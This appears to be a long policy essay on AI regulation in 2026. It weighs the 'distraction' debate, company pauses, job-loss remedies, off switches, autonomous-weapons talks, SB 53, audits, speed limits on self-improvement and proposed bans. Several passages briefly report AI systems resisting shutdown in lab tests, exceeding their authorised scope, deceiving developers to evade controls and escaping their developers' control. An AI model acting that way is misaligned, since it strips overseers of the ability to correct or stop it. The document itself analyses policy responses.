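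Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives executives too much influence over policy, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for problems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from harm that AI does today. They find the evidence for the first step weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. New money could also pay for work on both kinds of problem. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't a neutral source, though readers can check its reasoning.

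### What happened to attention, money and laws

Two findings count against the distraction argument. In online experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make people care less about present harms. Google searches for leading ethics researchers and organisations also mostly held steady or rose in the months after the spring of 2023, when the news widely covered extinction. These searches are a crude measure, because ChatGPT was making people more curious about AI in general.

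Ethics organisations also kept their funders. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants well in advance, so these commitments are better evidence against an immediate collapse in funding than against a slow shift.

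The first major American policy after the warnings was President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as more extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers would divert money and legislators' attention. She nevertheless called the order quite comprehensive.

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks events have supported neither the claim about individuals' opinions nor the claim about the groups that lobby governments. In his view, the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they generally refuse to work together.

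He may be giving up too much. Even if newspaper readers can worry about two things at once, a summit has a limited number of sessions. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt mainly with catastrophic ones, and the fourth had to cover democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments could handle present harms better, which is reasonable if they do so. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with expert staff had thus dropped one of the ethicists' main concerns, though fear of extinction was not the only cause, since the government also wanted to emphasise crime and national security.

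A weaker version of the argument, about who sets agendas and what institutions have the staff to do, therefore still holds. It gives ethicists a good reason to demand representation and funding, but no reason to think the danger of losing control of AI is imaginary.

### Does the alarm serve the companies?

Critics also suspect that companies gain from frightening people. A firm that says its product is powerful enough to end the world is advertising that power. It may also want rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or prefer to discuss extinction instead of its treatment of workers. When the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Gebru has pointed out that some of the people issuing warnings are also investing heavily in AI.

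Many signatories had no such interest. Swoboda and colleagues mention that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed with the executives, and Hinton had left Google that month partly so that he could speak freely. Turing and Good also wrote about the worry before the companies existed. Frightening customers and regulators is a risky way to sell something, since governments may restrict it.

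People who dispute the warnings have interests too. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he complained about speculative, futuristic predictions, and LeCun was its chief AI scientist when he accused the heads of rival labs of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. Meta gave away its models and had much to lose from such rules. If we dismissed every warning from a company with something to gain, we would have to dismiss these reassurances too.

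A motive doesn't show whether a claim is true, but it is a reason to give less weight to executives' opinions and more to evidence that outsiders can check. It is also a reason to notice when a company gives something up.

### Companies that pause and keep racing

By that standard, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the later attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

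OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again and, according to Reuters, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than signing an open letter. But each followed trouble with the companies' own systems, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to release a product that might break into its customers' computers.

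The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a situation in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that takes the same risks anyway, so an executive can sincerely want a slowdown and still race. An executive who doesn't want a slowdown can also use this argument as an excuse.

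Amodei proposed a way out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it moves.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg implied the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

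President Trump rejected the idea within days. Axios quoted him in September as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His opposition was a serious obstacle because the second and third steps depend on governments. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law unless the state approves, and no company can negotiate with China on America's behalf.

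The first step is the easiest to keep, but it slows companies the least because evaluators can report publicly how fast a company is moving but can't make it stop. Two months after Amodei called for restraint, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

### Unions, churches, populists and safety campaigners

Some unusual alliances have formed outside the companies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Unions, child-safety groups, several Republican governors and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had all opposed the ban. They agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but did not have to agree on how.

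In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Its supporters contrast two futures: one in which AI replaces people in more and more roles and power passes to unaccountable institutions, and one in which trustworthy AI helps people do more. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes the declaration as a letter for pro-human values and control over AI development. The word "replace" is useful for such a coalition because it can cover both a worker's fear of losing a job and a safety researcher's fear of losing the planet.

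The allies want different things. Unions want a say in how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America won contract terms in 2023 that stop studios from forcing writers to use it, and the Teamsters have campaigned for a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck. Religious leaders talk more about dignity. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and he described AI as a new challenge to dignity, justice and labour. Populists such as Bannon distrust the companies and their owners. Bannon has also warned that AI will wipe out entry-level office jobs. Safety campaigners want to prevent superintelligence, or delay it until someone knows how to control it.

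The Future of Life Institute has adapted its work to suit its allies. Early in 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human, and it began working with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, because an organisation known for warning about extinction is now spending money on something that already hurts children. The work may also be a way to reach people who would ignore warnings about superintelligence.

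The alliance will be strained when its members have to choose what to build instead of superintelligence. Many who signed the 2025 statement praised "controllable AI tools" for medicine, energy and education, but a controllable tool can still do a radiographer's or a teacher's job. A haulage company could still buy self-driving trucks under a ban on superintelligence, and a law requiring a human in every cab would not stop a program from improving itself in a data centre.

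## Laws and proposals that answer each worry

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, and the binding American rules came from the states. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass, as McQue points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Those voters could include people afraid of losing their jobs and people afraid of extinction, but few of the proposed laws would help both groups.

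### Helping people who lose their jobs

Most bills about job loss would help people after they lose their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay into an "AI Horizon Fund". Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the fund would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. These supporters include the heads of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers.

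Training helps only if it leads to a job that AI won't soon also do. A laid-off programmer who spends two years qualifying as an accountant may have moved from one exposed occupation to another.

Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The extension would be automatic, so Congress wouldn't have to agree on one during a crisis. But the clearest change so far, that firms hire fewer beginners, has happened without a jump in the jobless rate. Ordinary unemployment insurance also depends on past earnings, so it does little for a graduate who never got a first job.

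Wage insurance replaces part of the wages people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. A federal programme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A machinist who went from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and that the programme roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance would help if AI pushed people into lower-paid jobs, but it would be overwhelmed if wages collapsed everywhere at once, and it offers nothing to people who can't find work.

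A basic income goes to everybody, so nobody has to determine who lost work to AI. Paying $1,000 a month to each of America's roughly 265 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. In a large American trial, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. An economy with enormous output, like those Korinek and Suh describe, could afford a basic income more easily than one where AI has displaced only some office staff.

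Taxing companies that replace people is one way to pay for all this. The New York state senator Michelle Hinchey proposed such a tax in 2025 but later dropped it. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that she couldn't explain clearly enough where the money would go. Oliver Roberts, who helped revise her bill, objected that companies shouldn't pay a penalty for becoming more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work suggests a partial reply, since a machine that costs only slightly less than the worker it replaces adds little to output. But a tax office would struggle to tell such machines from more productive ones, or to decide whether a firm that grew without hiring had "replaced" anyone.

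Governments could also own part of AI companies and take a share of the profits. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* mentions a bill from Senator Sanders to create a public ownership system for AI. A public stake would pay out even if wages fell, but the government would then own part of the companies it has to regulate.

The public wants politicians to act on AI and work but isn't very committed to any one measure. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who read no political statement first, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were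 also more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one. But all three statements tested, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, and around 3% did.

### Counting the jobs that AI replaces

Several governments have started with the smaller step of counting the jobs affected. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter (Maruccia, *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal*), and the department would publish the results. House members introduced their own version in June 2026.

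Warner has also sponsored a voluntary scheme with Senator Ted Budd. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the scheme's supporters. Agencies could not treat a company less favorably for declining to take part, so the firms with the most embarrassing figures could stay out.

New York's weak reporting rule has revealed little about job losses from AI. Since 2025, the state has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether AI is a reason. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice cited AI in the first year. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Either New York's employers are an exception or many of them are not ticking the box. The employment lawyer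 Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the checkbox will achieve little without clear guidance.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, goes further by requiring employers to say which tasks they are automating, and with what kind of technology, when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff. The requirement starts in January 2027 according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, but in July according to Giella. Connecticut has had a disclosure rule since October.

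None of these notices cover an accounting firm that stops replacing juniors who leave. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 would require companies with more than 50 employees to also estimate how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. As of late July, the governor had not decided on it. The main objection is that such estimates would be guesswork. A manager who cancels three vacancies during a bad quarter, just after buying an AI system, may not know which was the reason.

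### A ban on firing by AI alone

California also passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind it or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily".

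SB 947 restricts how employers decide to fire someone, but not most of their reasons for doing so. A call centre could still dismiss its entire staff because a chatbot does their work, as long as a manager made the decision. The law therefore mainly addresses the concern about unfair automated decisions, which ethics researchers have raised for years.

Its author, Jerry McNerney, nevertheless defended it in language that would suit a speech about superintelligence. Speaking about software that monitors and scores employees, he said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

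Newsom had vetoed a broader version a year earlier, saying it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The narrower law still has the weakness that Conitzer's bail example illustrates, because a manager who has to confirm 80 low scores in an afternoon will probably confirm them all. The duty to look at evidence makes doing so harder to defend in court, but it doesn't give the manager more time.

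### Asimov's laws in the European Parliament

No legislature has passed a law against a robot uprising, but the European Parliament came close to discussing one in February 2017, when it voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on robots and civil law. The resolution's first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. Parliament also said that Asimov's laws should be understood as directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

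The European Parliament's resolution covered all three worries. Members asked the European Commission to monitor which kinds of jobs robots were creating and destroying, but rejected a proposed tax on robots. They also noted that AI might in the long term surpass human intellectual ability. In an annex, they told designers to build in kill switches.

Most of the resolution dealt with the more practical question of who should pay when a robot causes damage. Members suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected that this overestimated what robots could do and could let manufacturers avoid liability. The resolution did not bind the Commission. Its fictional opening probably did it no harm, since the proposals didn't depend on a robot revolt.

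### What an off switch can do

The off switch has lasted longer than Asimov's laws as a political idea. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 and found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. The respondents had volunteered for online panels. Most questions paired a policy with the strongest objection to it, but the off-switch question included no objection, so 86% probably overstates support.

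The institute notes that "off switch" can mean at least three things. Governments could control access to the chips that AI needs. Developers could restrict a model or withdraw access to it. Operators could cut the power or network connection to a data centre.

Which of these would work depends on where the AI is running. Cutting the power stops a model that runs in one building, but it doesn't stop a copy on rented computers abroad. Developers can't shut down copies of a model that others have already downloaded. The laboratory tests in which models interfered with shutdown also suggest that an off switch has to be somewhere the model can't reach. People may also hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals, banks and air traffic control depend on.

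California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches in the new Congress. Shutdown requirements would not protect jobs, because an employer has no reason to switch off a machine that does the work well.

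### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed "killer robots" for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A killer robot, or lethal autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that it needn't look like a soldier or even use AI. Many military drones don't qualify because a human operator chooses the targets.

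The campaign against autonomous weapons, nicknamed "killer robots", mostly concerns weapons that do roughly what somebody launched them to do, rather than machines that revolt. The Red Cross worries that commanders can't predict what such a weapon will hit and so can't protect civilians as the law requires. The UN human rights office asks who would be accountable for an unlawful killing, and fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain the weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

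The treaty's members met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on one. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, any one of them can block a decision.

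Early on 21 November they settled for a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had approved at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

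Opponents of a new treaty can argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that some defences must react faster than a person can, and that a country which gives up such weapons may face an enemy that hasn't. Software is also hard to inspect, because an update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. These are strong reasons to expect cheating, though they apply less to a ban on weapons that target people than to a ban on missile defences.

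A treaty would also matter indirectly for the other worries. Kulveit and colleagues fear that rulers with autonomous weapons would no longer need soldiers who might refuse orders. Christiano's second story also depends on armies of machines that people built before anything went wrong.

### What frontier laws say about losing control

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws to mention loss of control directly. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including one in which the model evades the control of its developer or user.

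Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would count only if it met another part of the definition, such as deception. A company could therefore lose control of its agents for days without clearly having to tell the state.

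The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public in November at about $1.5 trillion, so the fine matters less than the publicity. Critics of laws like SB 53 say that separate state rules burden companies and that a published plan can be vague. Supporters see these laws as a source of information. In June, Amodei described transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on work as ways to prepare for faster action later. He admitted that these were "not enough" in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026).

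The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control. The code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI models among the possible sources of that risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk under the European Commission's supervision, so the code's effect depends heavily on how firmly officials question the companies.

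### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Some AI companies have set thresholds for how capable a model can become at AI research before they tighten their safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one between two OpenAI model generations would take about four weeks. OpenAI said that if a model reached "Critical", it would halt development until it had adequate safeguards.

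The second sign would give a late warning. If each generation takes four weeks and the company waits three months to be sure, it will have built about three more generations by then. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace, which would be well below the threshold. OpenAI included the first sign to catch the danger earlier, but people could argue for a long time about whether an agent is superhuman at research.

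Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. This is the main argument for putting thresholds into law. The argument against is that a number set by law may be out of date before the next legislative session.

### Who checks the companies?

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord on superintelligence, which relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company that dismissed its auditor would therefore face no legal penalty.

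Campaigners therefore want to make audits compulsory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. Illinois lawmakers have taken up independent audits in SB 315, and California has created a registry of AI auditors, according to ITPro. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

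An audit's value depends on the auditor's access, independence and methods. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't publish much of its evidence. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that the available evaluators have so many financial and personal ties to Anthropic that compulsory auditing would put the company's friends in charge of its competitors. A woman in one of Engagious' liberal focus groups raised a similar doubt, asking, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Even if Hot Air exaggerates the evaluators' influence, its concern is a good reason for a public body to choose the auditors.

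### A speed limit for self-improvement

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general duty to pace progress (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The law would let the government block the use of a model that failed its tests, even inside the company. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

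Such a wait targets the part of the process that matters most for an intelligence explosion, which is the time each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord's analysis found that runaway growth requires this time to keep shrinking. A 60-day wait would limit a company to six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, as Parekh reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). That would allow up to 26 rounds a year, so it would hardly slow a company that now takes months over each model.

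The wait would not limit how much each model could improve on the last, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. If that model already did most of the research, progress would continue. Reviewers would still gain time to examine the new model before it influenced the next one.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* overstates this delay by describing it as a halt to development of the company's most advanced models.

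### Bans and treaties

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build AI safely.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that surpasses human capabilities and pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules exist. Sanders plans to introduce it again in January. His reasons have shifted. In December 2025 he asked what people would do when they "have no jobs", as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. A year later he led with human extinction and listed job loss among the lesser dangers.

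The change matters because a ban on superintelligence suits the second reason much better than the first. A pause on all advanced systems would delay further job losses, but also any medicines and cheaper goods those systems might produce.

A national ban does not bind other countries, so some campaigners want a treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. The proposal is specific enough to enforce, but it would require the United States and China to open their data centres to inspection and give up a technology in which both have invested heavily. Enforcement could be dangerous if a government suspected a rival of hiding chips.

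Public support for a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about temporarily banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most Americans therefore seem closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's, though few probably had either man's plan in mind.

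### If only one worry were true

The measures overlap less than the speeches that promote them. Suppose that only one of the three worries turned out to be real:

| Measure | Only job loss is real | Only a robot uprising is real | Only self-improving AI beyond control is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, wage insurance | Helps while other jobs exist | No help | No help |
| Basic income, public stakes in AI companies | Helps, if the money reaches people | No help | No help |
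| Reports of AI layoffs | Measures the problem | No help | No help |
| Human review of dismissals | Stops some unfair dismissals | No help | No help |
| Off switch | No help | Helps, if the machines can't disable it | Helps, if people notice in time |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | No help | Leaves fewer armed machines | Leaves a rogue system less to seize |
| Safety plans and incident reports | No help | Some warning | Some warning |
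| Audits with power to block a model | No help if the model is safe | Helps, if tests reveal hostility | Helps, if tests reveal the wrong goals |
| Waiting period before self-improvement | Slight delay | Slight delay | Slows the loop |
| Ban on superintelligence | No help with today's AI | Prevents the strongest machines | Helps, if countries enforce it |
| Limits on computing power | Keeps AI labour scarcer | Slows development | Slows research |

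Wage insurance would not reduce a country's risk from a runaway system. A model that passes every audit and follows every instruction could still put millions of people out of work, so someone who believes in both dangers has to support at least two sets of laws.

Limits on computing power are the main exception. They slow AI research if experiments are the bottleneck, and they protect wages by keeping AI expensive to use.

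A limit on computing would slow growth, including in fields where AI threatens nobody's job. A fixed limit would also become less effective as software improves. If better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the same amount of computing achieves about six times as much after a year and 40 times as much after two. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit, although scarcer computing might also slow the software improvements.

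Opposition to data centres could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in 2026, and Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Many opponents care about electricity bills and water. A local ban may only move the data centre to another state. Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without rules on AI, but only 38% still wanted the ban when the alternative came with safety standards and job protections such as retraining.

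### One bill for two worries

In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers both loss of control and jobs. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems, and a developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would study incidents including loss of control, scheming by AI systems and serious damage to "healthy labor markets". The department would also have to suggest ways to manage superintelligence, and could consider nationalisation.

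Studying both risks in one place makes sense because the same tests of what a model can do are relevant to each. But Congress could use the tests only to estimate how many jobs a model might affect, and would need other measures to help people who lose their income. The bill would also give a government department access to the companies' most valuable secrets, which thieves and spies would want. Testing before release may come too late to guard against self-improvement, since a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. Amodei's proposal to assess models before internal use deals with that problem better.

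Engagious put six policies to its focus groups: Energy Department testing, incident reports, a kill switch, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to act if Congress doesn't, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general. Most of the conservative men who feared that China would ignore American rules supported a binding international agreement. The recommended script begins with jobs, but none of the six policies would protect jobs or replace lost ones.

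### When one remedy undermines another

A government that plans to use AI profits to support displaced workers needs those profits to grow. In the earlier example of a country that depends on AI, five companies provided most of the government's revenue. If a safety regulator there asked for a six-month halt, the finance minister would have to consider how to pay for pensions. Public stakes in AI companies have the same drawback, since every citizen would lose money when the regulator blocked a model.

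Developing AI faster to pay for redistribution makes this conflict worse. It brings forward both the tax revenue and the dangerous systems, and leaves less time to check those systems. Korinek and Suh's results suggest that it could also hurt the people it is meant to help, because wages do worst when automation moves faster than investment. A government could reduce the conflict by setting up its tax or fund early and saving the money, as Norway does with its oil revenue, so that benefits don't depend on any one year's profits.

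Federal and state laws can also conflict. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years while setting national rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A single national standard would be simpler for companies and could reach further than any state's. But depending on its wording, it could also suspend protections that safety campaigners and unions have won in states such as California. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate it until Congress passes its own law.
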